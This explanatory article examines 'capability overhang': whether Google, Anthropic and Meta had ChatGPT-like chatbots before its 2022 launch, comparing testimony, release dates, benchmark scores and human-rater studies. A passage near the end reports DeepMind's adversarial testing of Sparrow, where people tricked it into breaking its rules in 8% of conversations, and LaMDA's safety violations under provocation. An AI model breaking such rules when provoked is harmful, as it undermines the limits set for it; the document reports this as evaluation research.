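# Capability overhang: what AI developers had before release, and how fast it spread afterwards

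## What counts as having a capability before its release

In artificial intelligence, a capability overhang is ability that a trained model has but the public does not yet use, either because the developer has not released the model or because users have not discovered or adopted what it can do. The most familiar dispute over one began in late November 2022, when OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, released its chatbot ChatGPT free on the web. The public and much of the press took it for a breakthrough. People who worked on such systems were less sure that OpenAI had built something nobody else had. It might only have been the first to show something that several laboratories kept in-house.

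At a Google all-hands meeting in December, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had LaMDA for a while?", as Entrepreneur recounted from a CNBC report. Google had announced LaMDA, its conversational model, in May 2021. A month after the meeting, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed in an online lecture that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models, according to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, quoted LeCun as calling ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary", though "well put together". Carpenter reported that AI researchers generally agreed with LeCun about the technology, but argued that public reception also mattered, because people had taken to ChatGPT and not to Meta's own attempts.

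LeCun was talking about techniques and Carpenter about products, so they can both be right. Anyone who claims a rival "already had" ChatGPT has to specify which part the rival had.

### What a developer builds and what it sells

A language model is a program that computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers build language models in two stages.

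In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to improve its predictions over an enormous body of text. This is the expensive stage. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence also comes from this stage, and that most other methods in modern AI merely harness the result. A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may well produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web.

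Post-training turns this text-continuer into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI (2022) described the method it used for ChatGPT, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its launch post. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI tuned the model on these together with older instruction-following data. The trainers then ranked several replies to the same message from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies roughly as the trainers would. It then tuned the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to produce replies that score well. OpenAI went through this process several times.

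People can use a model through an application programming interface (API) or a chat product. An API lets other people's software send text to a model on the developer's computers and get text back, usually for a fee. In a chat product, a person types and reads replies on a page or in an app. The conversation stays in view, and ChatGPT also has a filter for unsafe content. The difference matters because when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, OpenAI was already selling access to close relatives of the chatbot's underlying model through its API.

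Whether other laboratories already had ChatGPT's abilities depends heavily on how much of them came from pretraining and how much from post-training. If post-training mostly draws out what pretraining put there, then every laboratory with a good pretrained model had most of ChatGPT, and LeCun's claim about "half a dozen startups" is well supported. If post-training adds a great deal, a rival could have an equally good pretrained model and still be many months from a chatbot people would want to talk to. Pachocki leans towards the first view, but he concedes that training models to reason in writing before they answer greatly increases what they can do without improving their prediction of text at all.

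### Unreleased, undiscovered and unused ability

Writers use "capability overhang" for three situations that have little in common except that somebody is missing out.

The clearest case is an unreleased model, whose abilities the developer knows about but the public cannot use. Google's LaMDA was largely in this position in 2022, as was Anthropic's early Claude, and it is happening again now. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources for the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. As public evidence, Mills points to mathematical proofs that the two companies produced with unreleased models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented. A published proof shows that an ability exists, but it is little evidence of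 how far the model exceeds the public one at anything else. Outsiders depend mostly on what insiders choose to tell them about that.

Undiscovered abilities are those that even the developer does not know about. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, used "capability overhang" in this sense when OpenAI announced GPT-4. Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that GPT-4, "like GPT-3 before it, has a capability overhang", and that at release neither OpenAI nor the firms deploying the model had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". He expected that spring's uses to look comparatively dumb in hindsight, as people found smarter ones over months and years through "collective discovery". He also inferred that nobody knew the full range of possible misuse.

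Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Amodei recalled that during training the team found GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, neither of which they had anticipated. They learned that it could also build websites in JavaScript only after the release, from a user's tweet. He said a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" before finding out some of what a model can do. Matuschak's other example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. People discovered this long after OpenAI had built GPT-3. A laboratory that keeps a model to itself may therefore know less about it than the public would after a few months of using it. Testimony about what a company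 "had" in 2022 can be wrong in either direction, because executives may exaggerate an ability to make the company look less outpaced, or may not have known the model had it.

In 2026, OpenAI promoted the use of "capability overhang" to mean unused ability, where a model is on sale and some customers get a great deal out of it but most do not. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, defines it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. These definitions differ, since a firm may use a tool heavily and gain nothing from it. OpenAI measured only use, by counting the tokens that models spent on reasoning before they replied to subscribers on the same paid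 plan. A user at the 95th percentile consumed seven times as many as the median user.

That measures demand more than missed capability, and OpenAI admits that it is an imperfect proxy. A person who has only easy questions to ask is not missing any capability they could use. The phrase is also convenient for a company that sells subscriptions. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that OpenAI and Microsoft executives were both arguing that users, not models, were the bottleneck, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, took up the theme after the World Economic Forum in Davos. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), called such talk "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit". On this view, if people use a chatbot twice a week and cannot think what else to do with it, the problem is the product. OpenAI's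 figures cannot settle which explanation is right, because both predict a large gap between the keenest users and the rest.

What a claim about overhang means depends on which sense of the word is used. In OpenAI's usage of January 2026, a "growing overhang" means that customers are falling further behind the public models. In the situation Mills describes, the public models lag behind the private ones, and either gap could close while the other widens.

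The older term "hardware overhang" causes further confusion because it refers to the supply of computing hardware, not to what a trained model can do. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) applies it to a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software, so the first such system could become many at once. A later forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, says that researchers use the phrase in several incompatible ways and advises them to avoid it or define it each time.

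### Three dates and two differences

We need three dates to measure how far ahead a developer was. T0 is the date the developer first has a working model with a given ability, T1 is the date it releases that model to the public, and T2 is the date another developer first has a comparable model. The pre-release gap is T1 − T0, and the catch-up lag is T2 − T1.

Take an invented case. A firm called Alder has a working model in January and releases it in September, so its pre-release gap is eight months. Its competitor Birch has a comparable model the following March. The catch-up lag is six months, and six months is what the trade press will report as Alder's lead. But Alder had the ability in January, fourteen months before Birch did. The lag counted from release understates the true lead by exactly the pre-release gap:

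T2 − T0 = (T2 − T1) + (T1 − T0)

Suppose instead that Birch had its model in June of the first year and told nobody. T2 then comes before T1, and the catch-up lag is minus three months. A negative lag means that the rival already had the capability when the leader released it, which is what LeCun and the Google employee claimed about ChatGPT. Alder still had its model first, in January, five months before Birch, although no outsider could have known this.

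Outsiders also seldom know T2, because they see only Birch's launch. Suppose Birch independently develops a model by June and puts it on sale in December, three months after Alder's launch. Observers would wrongly conclude that Birch needed those three months to copy Alder's product. The interval between launches equals the true lead only if both firms hold their models back for equally long. Here Alder waited eight months and Birch six, so the three-month interval is two months shorter than the true lead of five months. A short interval between launches is therefore weak evidence that a technology is easy to copy, unless observers know something about what the second firm had beforehand.

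### Why the dates are hard to fix

T0 for ChatGPT depends on which stage of development counts as having the capability. According to OpenAI's launch post, ChatGPT was built on a model in the GPT-3.5 series "which finished training in early 2022". If T0 is the end of that training, the pre-release gap is at least eight months. If T0 is the end of post-training for dialogue, the gap is shorter, possibly only weeks, but the post doesn't date that step. T0 could also be the day staff first used the model in their own work, which can fall before post-training is complete. For the question of 2022, the end of post-training seems the fairest choice, because people were impressed by the conversation. The same choice has to apply to Google and Meta. Otherwise it would be easy to credit a rival with "having ChatGPT" from the day its pretraining ended while dating ChatGPT from its launch.

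When a model has an ability that its developer has not yet discovered, T0 could be either the date the model gained the ability or the date the developer noticed it. GPT-3 could, in some sense, do chain-of-thought reasoning from 2020, but OpenAI could not have used or sold that ability before noticing it.

T1 is only slightly firmer. Before ChatGPT appeared, Google had already given the public limited access to LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) describes three specific demonstrations, much narrower than ChatGPT's open-ended conversation. Whether that was a release depends on whether one means the model or the ability. Some models may never reach T1. Mills reports a debate at OpenAI and Anthropic over keeping future frontier models for internal use only. For such a model, the pre-release gap has only a minimum length,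 which grows every day. Even careful charts can mix release dates with evaluation dates. When OpenAI plotted its models' progress in November 2026, one point stood for a model that was still internal, so the horizontal axis gives the "release or evaluation date", according to the caption in Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

### What makes a rival's model comparable

T2 depends on the word "comparable", and a model can pass one test of it and fail the next.

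Scores on a shared test are the easiest to compare. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers publish log-perplexity, the average error a model makes in predicting the next token of text that it did not see in training. A lower score is better. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes it as "essentially pretraining loss", and two models with the same score may differ widely once their developers have tuned them. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki gives this caveat himself. He also warns that laboratories test on different texts, so their scores are not directly comparable.

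Judging conversation directly comes closer to measuring what people noticed in ChatGPT, but the results can mislead. In March 2023, Stanford researchers tuned a small model from Meta on replies they had bought from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, at a total cost of about $600. Clark reports that in a blind comparison of answers to a set of instructions, their model, Alpaca, won 90 times and OpenAI's won 89. Clark cautiously wrote that Alpaca's performance "superficially seems close", and a near-tie on one set of short instructions cannot show that the small model would hold up over long conversations or hard problems. Stanford also could not have sold Alpaca, because OpenAI's terms of service forbade customers to train commercial competitors on its outputs.

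The most demanding standard is a product that a company can afford to run and is willing to release under its own name. Meta had trouble meeting this standard. It took down the demo of Galactica, its language model for science, after three days of complaints about bias and errors, and Carpenter recalls that the answers from its chatbot BlenderBot 3 had varied between incoherent, offensive and conspiratorial. On cost, Evans observes that 90% or more of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and that OpenAI wanted advertising partly to afford to give them its most powerful models, which are expensive.

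Willingness to release a model is harder to assess because it depends on the company, not just the model. Jeff Dean, who led AI at Google, told the December meeting that chatbots make things up, and that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT despite the same defect, which it listed first among the chatbot's limitations on launch day. So Google's lack of a chatbot in 2022 is not by itself good evidence of whether LaMDA was worse than ChatGPT or as good. Google could have held back a comparable model out of caution, but a company with a weaker model would have had the same reason to plead caution.

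## What developers say they had before ChatGPT

Anthropic makes the most specific claim, that it had a chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and could have released it before ChatGPT but decided not to. People at Google say they had a conversational model and reasons for not releasing it to the public. Yann LeCun of Meta made a looser claim, that everybody in the field had much the same technology.

### Anthropic's withheld Claude

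The earliest of Anthropic's accounts is a short passage in *Core views on AI safety*, posted on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between the model and the "public state of the art" had narrowed.

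A year later, Perrigo gave a more dramatic account in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile based on three days at the company's headquarters and interviews with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and nine senior employees. According to Perrigo, Amodei had to decide in the summer of 2022 whether to release a chatbot that his company of about fifty people had just finished training. It was "far more powerful than anything he had seen before", and the team was in awe of it. He kept it in-house for more safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

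"Anything he had seen" is a weak standard because Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020. He had seen GPT-3 up close, but he would not normally have seen what OpenAI built over the next year and a half.

Amodei has since told the story himself at least twice. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the host said a cynic would call the company's talk of its mission marketing, and asked for specific examples. Amodei cited the first Claude. He said Anthropic had delayed it "roughly six months" because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of an arms race, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei thinks Anthropic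 probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting until someone else released a chatbot.

These accounts do not put the model at quite the same date. NDTV gives March 2023 as the month of Claude's public launch, and counting back from there shows how far they differ:

| Account | What Anthropic had, and when | Time until public launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | First version trained in spring 2022 | About 9 to 12 months |
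| Perrigo, 2024 | Training just finished, some three months before ChatGPT | About 6 to 7 months |
| Council on Foreign Relations, early 2025 | A model it could have released "just before ChatGPT" | Roughly 6 months |
| The Singju Post, February 2026 | An "early version", before ChatGPT | More than 3 months |

Perrigo's chronology and Amodei's figure of six months both imply a date of late August or September 2022, which conflicts with the spring date. Anthropic may have finished pretraining in the spring and spent the following months tuning the model for conversation, or the spring model may have been an earlier, weaker one. None of the accounts settles this. If we count only a model that was ready to talk to people, six months is the better estimate of how long Anthropic had Claude before releasing it, but that estimate relies on statements by Amodei and his staff.

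Anthropic may well have had a tuned chatbot some months before the public could use ChatGPT, but none of this shows that it had one before OpenAI did. The model underneath ChatGPT dates from early 2022, so it is about as old as the spring version of Claude, or slightly older. Neither company has published the dates that would show which had a tuned chatbot first, or by how long.

OpenAI also had a better model, GPT-4, in development. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the end of GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before its March 2023 release. That would be August 2022, around the time Amodei was deciding what to do with Claude. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the forum copy of Anthropic's post, wondered whether Claude had been ahead of public models but not private ones. The GPT-4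 date fits this guess, as does Anthropic's wording, which compares Claude only with public models.

In the 2026 podcast, Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang" and added that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". He was describing something closer to an edge that two or three companies had over everyone else than to a temporary edge for Anthropic, which is how NDTV explained the overhang. The companies could keep that edge only while none of them released anything.

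Anthropic's stated reasons for holding Claude back also changed between accounts. In 2023 it said it had put safety research ahead of deployment. In the same post it worried that safety-minded work might speed up the release of dangerous systems, but it did not give this as a reason for holding Claude back. By 2026 Amodei was giving the arms race as the reason. He may have become more willing to discuss it, but the later account is also more flattering, and Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and acclaim.

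### Google's LaMDA and the people who tried it

Outsiders had some access to Google's LaMDA before ChatGPT's release, so the case for this model depends less on executives' memories. From August 2022, the public could try narrow demonstrations of it in AI Test Kitchen. A few professional writers could use it much more freely. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article, describes Wordcraft, an experimental writing assistant that Google derived from LaMDA and offered to several authors.

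The novelist Robin Sloan was one of them, and he soon found Wordcraft of little use. He said the best AI of the time was impressive enough to raise his expectations, but then let him down in countless small ways because it had no idea what was going on. Google's paper on the project reported mixed reactions. Some of the writers liked Wordcraft as a research tool. They asked it for rabbit breeds and their magical qualities, or about Venice in 1700, and it worked like a faster and more decisive search engine. But the prose it wrote was dull and full of clichés.

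Sloan thought ChatGPT was also nowhere near a human as a literary assistant, so this doesn't prove that LaMDA was worse. Novelists are a hard audience for any chatbot. The writers' praise is more informative, because quick and direct answers to odd questions were a large part of what people came to like about ChatGPT. LaMDA could evidently give some of those answers, but this evidence comes from a handful of curious writers rather than millions of users, and the paper was Google's own.

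The best evidence about Google's motives comes from Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research there. In an interview with the Associated Press four weeks before ChatGPT's release, he said Google would not "at this stage" let people produce AI output in bulk without controls. He did not think it would be responsible for Google "to be the people driving that". He also admitted that he found the excitement over OpenAI's image generator "a little bit annoying", since Google had developed so much of the technology. His statement deserves more weight than the Google executives' appeals to caution in December because he made it before they had an embarrassment to explain, even though it was published only in February.

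Blake Lemoine, a former Google software engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (January 2023) that Google had intended to release LaMDA fully to the public at the end of 2022. His account differs from Ghahramani's, but both can be right if Google was planning a release with tight controls. If Lemoine is right about a full release, Google was only weeks from launching its own chatbot when ChatGPT came out, and its policy of caution was less settled than executives later suggested.

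The Philadelphia Inquirer also drew on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some of them anonymous. For years, Google staff had sent memos proposing a chat function for search. They understood that the company hesitated because a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and because Google might be liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarised. One former researcher said Google did not want the responsibility of giving people one authoritative answer. Others were frustrated that the company never turned its most advanced work into products, for fear of bad publicity.

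Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, doubted that the people warning of harm ever had the power to stop a product. She thought Google was slow because it had no business reason strong enough to justify risking its reputation. She had a grievance against the company, but the employees' remarks about advertising and liability support her explanation. These business reasons explain Google's restraint, but they are not evidence that the chatbot was good.

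### What LeCun claimed, and what Meta had shown

LeCun made his remarks in a video meeting with reporters and executives in January 2023. According to ZDNet's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, New York Times journalist Cade Metz had asked him whether the public would ever associate Meta's AI laboratory with breakthroughs the way it did OpenAI, a question that invited him to defend his employer.

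ZDNet quotes him as saying that, besides Google and Meta, half a dozen startups "basically have very similar technology" to ChatGPT. Other outlets strengthened this claim. Popular Science, for example, reported that they have very similar large language models. But a laboratory can have the technology, meaning the methods and people who can use them, without having trained a model as good as OpenAI's.

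LeCun's argument supports only the weaker claim. He pointed out that Google had introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind all these models, in 2017, and that Yoshua Bengio had built the first neural language model about twenty years earlier. He compared OpenAI's achievement to the self-driving car that won a US government race in 2005, which was very well engineered but not a scientific advance. This history shows that OpenAI's rivals knew the techniques. To show that they had also built a chatbot as good as ChatGPT, he would have needed to name one, and ZDNet names neither the startups nor any such chatbot of theirs. LeCun later made a more modest point in a tweet quoted by Carpenter, saying he was correcting a perception that ChatGPT was "far ahead of everyone else".

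He also said that Google and Meta had no such product because both had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up". This explanation is hard to accept for Meta, which had already released two such systems, BlenderBot 3 about three months before ChatGPT and Galactica only weeks before it.

LeCun blamed BlenderBot's failure on safety measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him as saying that it was boring "because it was made safe", for instance by changing the subject when a user asked about religion. A person familiar with Meta's deliberations confirmed that staff had to answer questions about possible risks before each launch, and that public-relations staff reviewed some projects. But Popular Science recalls that BlenderBot's answers turned offensive within days of its launch. Safety measures wouldn't explain that, so the underlying model or its tuning probably had problems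 too.

Of the three companies, only Meta made a claim that outsiders could check against a public chatbot, and its claim held up worst. That should make us a little more sceptical of the other two. Before August 2022, someone at Meta could have sincerely said that the company had a chatbot and was holding it back out of caution.

### Surprise among people who already knew chatbots

Many laboratory staff and their friends apparently didn't find ChatGPT familiar, though they should have if several laboratories already had the equivalent. Buck, who narrates Buck and Anders, recalls that the "ChatGPT moment" seemed to surprise everyone, including the people who had worked on it. It surprised him too, even though he had already talked to chatbots built on language models.

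Buck can speak directly only to his own surprise. He also mentions ChatGPT as an example of people being surprised "about model capabilities or the public reaction to them", but an engineer who knew what the model could do might still have been surprised that a million people signed up within five days. If only the reaction was unexpected, the surprise is no evidence against the claim that rivals had similar models. It does suggest that nobody, including OpenAI, fully understood what they had. This makes it harder to believe that Anthropic or Google foresaw a success the size of ChatGPT's and passed it up on principle.

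Others accepted that the underlying models were similar and attributed OpenAI's advantage to tuning. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that ChatGPT's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. But OpenAI had been releasing its models to the public, and he said it had spent two years collecting feedback on them from many people. In its launch post, OpenAI credited trainers who wrote and ranked conversations, so Riedl may have overrated the role of ordinary users, but his broader point that OpenAI's advantage lay in the feedback still holds.

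Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google to found Character.AI, which lets users create chatbots in the style of real or imaginary people. He said that engagement rose by more than 30 percent the first time he applied users' feedback to the product. He was promoting his own company, and engagement is a poor measure of ability. Still, if one round of feedback can make that much difference to how long people want to talk to a chatbot, a model that nobody outside the company has used is probably missing something.

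Carpenter attributed ChatGPT's popularity partly to its having reached a certain threshold of reliability. We would expect such a difference in reliability if the laboratories were close together in pretraining and further apart in everything after it.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

Everyone quoted here on the companies' behalf had something to gain. Withholding Claude made Anthropic look principled, and withholding LaMDA made Google look responsible at a time when investors and its own staff feared it had fallen behind. LeCun was defending a laboratory that had just had two bad launches. All of them except Ghahramani spoke after ChatGPT's success had made it valuable to have had similar technology first.

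Another problem with LeCun's claim is that people inside AI companies don't reliably know what other AI companies are doing. Buck and Anders say that employees have to wait for news of competitors much as outsiders do, although some companies are good at tracking rumours. They also repeat a story they had only heard, that OpenAI kept its later method for training models to reason in writing fairly secret while wrongly assuming that other companies already knew about it. If OpenAI could overestimate its rivals, LeCun could also have overestimated half a dozen startups.

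Some of Amodei's testimony goes against his own interest, though, and I would trust those parts more no matter who said them.

He weakens his own story by admitting that a couple of other companies could see the same thing, and LeCun did not help Meta by saying that startups had its technology too. The two men had different reasons for speaking, but both describe a field in which several companies were close together. An example from Buck and Anders fits this description. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which concern how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text, before Google's DeepMind published them.

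Evidence from before ChatGPT's launch supports some of the claims better than others. The claims about LaMDA have the strongest support, because Google announced it in 2021, outside writers used a tool built on it, and a Google executive explained the company's policy of restraint while it was still in force. That evidence doesn't show whether the public would have liked LaMDA as much as ChatGPT. Meta's models were also public, and they are evidence against the idea that Meta had an equal of ChatGPT in 2022.

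The withheld Claude has the least support of this kind. Perrigo mentions only internal safety testing, and neither Amodei's two retellings nor Anthropic's March 2023 post cites an outside test of the model. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei repeated his view that only mass use reveals what a model can do. If he is right, Anthropic could not have known in the summer of 2022 how Claude compared with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not yet released. It is believable that Claude existed by then, since Anthropic said so within months and has not changed its account. Judging how good it was requires papers and test results from the time.

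## Published results and side-by-side tests, 2020 to 2023

Between December 2021 and ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, OpenAI's rivals published at least nine papers on their own language models. These papers are better evidence than anything executives said in 2023, because they were written before the companies had ChatGPT's success to explain away. As is usual in company papers, though, the developers chose which tests to run and which results to print.

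### What the rivals had in print

OpenAI had set the mark in 2020 with GPT-3, a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) with 175 billion parameters. The nine papers describe these successors and competitors:

| Paper | Model and developer | Parameters | Tuned for dialogue? | Who could use it before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | 280 billion | Only in side experiments | DeepMind staff |
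| January 2022 | LaMDA, Google | 137 billion | Yes | Google staff and a few writers; the public in narrow demonstrations |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla, DeepMind | 70 billion | No | DeepMind staff |
| April 2022 | PaLM, Google | 540 billion | No | Google staff |
| April 2022 | "Helpful and harmless" assistant, Anthropic | 52 billion | Yes | Anthropic staff and paid raters |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3, Meta | 175 billion | Yes | The public |
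| September 2022 | Sparrow, DeepMind | 70 billion | Yes | DeepMind staff and paid raters |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM, Google | 540 billion | For instructions, not dialogue | Google staff |
| November 2022 | Galactica, Meta | 120 billion | No | The public, though the demo lasted three days |

A publication date shows only that a developer had the model by then. The developer may have had it much earlier. DeepMind, a sister laboratory of Google's research division, had Gopher long before publishing it.

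Four of the nine models were chatbots, but the public could talk freely to only one of them, Meta's BlenderBot 3. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported that human raters found it better than existing dialogue agents, including Meta's own earlier ones. The public reacted badly to it a few days later, so the existing agents were evidently poor too.

Google also had part of the tuning technique more than a year before ChatGPT. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google researchers trained a model on many language tasks phrased as instructions, then tested it on kinds of task they had left out of the training. The model did well on many of these.

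### Exam scores

The easiest way to compare the base models is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects. In the usual version, the tester shows the model five solved questions and then a new one, and the model only has to give the letter of the right answer.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind reported that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, over seven points more than Gopher. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, at 70.0%, below two Google models, U-PaLM (a version of PaLM with some extra pretraining) at 70.7% and Flan-PaLM at 75.2%. On this exam, DeepMind was within three points of GPT-3.5 eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and Google had passed it by October 2022.

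OpenAI printed the best outside results on other tests too, and most of those also came from Google:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Google's model |
|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC) | 85.2% | 85.2% (PaLM) |
| Common-sense pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | 81.6% | 85.1% (PaLM) |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 64.1 | 70.8 (PaLM) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.1% | 58.8% (Minerva, a PaLM trained further on mathematics) |
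| Python programming (HumanEval) | 48.1% | 26.2% (PaLM) |

PaLM was given fewer worked examples than GPT-3.5 on the science and reading tests, so if anything these figures understate PaLM's ability. The exception is programming, where GPT-3.5 solved nearly twice as many problems as PaLM. People who asked ChatGPT for code in its first weeks were using an ability in which OpenAI had a real lead over Google's general model.

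Still, equal exam scores are weak evidence of equal skill at conversation. A model answering multiple-choice questions doesn't have to work out what a user wants, keep track of earlier messages, admit ignorance or stop at a sensible length. Post-training teaches most of this, and these exams barely measure it. OpenAI found that base GPT-4 and the version tuned on human feedback did equally well on multiple-choice questions on average. Anthropic found much the same with its larger models, whose scores stayed level after tuning as long as the prompt included worked examples. A rival's high score on such a test therefore doesn't show whether it had a chatbot or only a base model.

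Scores also depend on the test procedure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 71% on MMLU with five worked examples and 63% with none. That difference is larger than Flan-PaLM's lead over GPT-3.5.

Meta's Galactica shows that a model can score well on benchmarks and still be a poor product. *Galactica* (2022) reports 20.4% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, against 8.8% for PaLM, which has more than four times as many parameters. The paper's abstract, which *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024) reproduces, also reports that Galactica beat Chinchilla on the mathematical parts of MMLU by 41.3% to 35.7% and outperformed the latest GPT-3 at recalling LaTeX equations. Meta still withdrew the demo within days because of what the model wrote when people used it.

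### How raters judged the unreleased chatbots

Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had all paid people to judge their chatbots' replies before ChatGPT came out. The companies asked their judges different questions, so nobody can rank the chatbots from the answers, but the answers show roughly how often each chatbot failed.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) collected replies to 1,477 short conversations and had five raters label each reply. A reply counted as sensible if at least three raters said it made sense and didn't contradict anything said earlier. LaMDA's replies passed 92.3% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" gets 70%. Raters found 79% of LaMDA's replies specific to the conversation and about a quarter of them interesting.

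When people tried to provoke LaMDA, 4.8% of its replies broke Google's safety rules. Among replies that made claims about the world, raters could not trace 26.8% to a known source, even though LaMDA could use a search system before answering.

Another experiment by Thoppilan and colleagues comes closest to measuring what a ChatGPT user would care about. They had LaMDA play Mount Everest, to teach people about the mountain, and then a music recommender. Raters called 65% of its messages helpful in the first role and 57% in the second, compared with 18% and 31% for the same base model without tuning. Most of LaMDA's usefulness as Mount Everest therefore came from post-training, even though the tuning data was less than 0.001% of the size of the pretraining data. This is good evidence that a strong base model alone did not amount to a chatbot, though it also suggests that a laboratory with the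 right raters could close the gap cheaply.

The quality of LaMDA's replies varied across the transcripts more than the average scores show. LaMDA could banter in character as a talking seal and make up puns. But when a user asked how many of 184,624 apples would remain after giving away 18,371, it answered six. It sometimes promised to answer a question later and never did, or tried to end the conversation early. Thoppilan and colleagues said this was not the final LaMDA and described their work as a recipe for eventually making versions fit for production.

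DeepMind's Sparrow was a tuned version of Chinchilla that could search Google and show users the evidence it found. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) reported that raters judged 78% of its answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported. The researchers also wrote rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice, and asked people to trick it into breaking a particular rule, which they did in 8% of conversations. Sparrow was no better than the untuned version at resisting requests for medical advice or stereotypes, partly because it found web pages that supported bad answers.

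Some of the researchers then checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They admitted that anyone looking for errors would find them easily. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT included no comparable figure, so it is hard to say whether Sparrow was less reliable.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) relied mainly on human preferences. Raters held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's assistant, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the better one. Their choices show how often people preferred one model to another, but not how often a model failed, since the better of two replies may still be wrong. Anthropic also hired professional writers to play the assistant, and raters preferred the model's replies to theirs about 57% of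 the time.

Bai and colleagues warned readers to treat that result with caution, because it came from a test that favoured their model and may not represent real tasks. Their raters also agreed with Anthropic's own researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The raters seldom checked facts, and often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The 57% therefore shows that Anthropic had a model whose replies people liked on a first reading. Much of ChatGPT's early success rested on the same quality, but the result falls far short of showing that Anthropic's model was equal to ChatGPT.

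The Anthropic paper also helps date the withheld Claude. By April 2022, people outside the company had been chatting with a tuned assistant that Anthropic retrained roughly every week for about five weeks. This fits Anthropic's statement that it trained the first version of Claude that spring. Anthropic therefore had a working chatbot of some kind at least seven months before ChatGPT and about eleven months before Claude's public launch, longer than the six months Amodei remembers. It is unclear whether this was the model he considered releasing that summer.

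Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant were also closer to ChatGPT in method than LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 were. Glaese and colleagues point out that Google did not use reinforcement learning for LaMDA or ask raters to choose between competing replies, and nor did Meta for BlenderBot 3. Both steps were central to making ChatGPT. LeCun's remark that everyone had very similar technology was truer of DeepMind and Anthropic than of his own laboratory at Meta.

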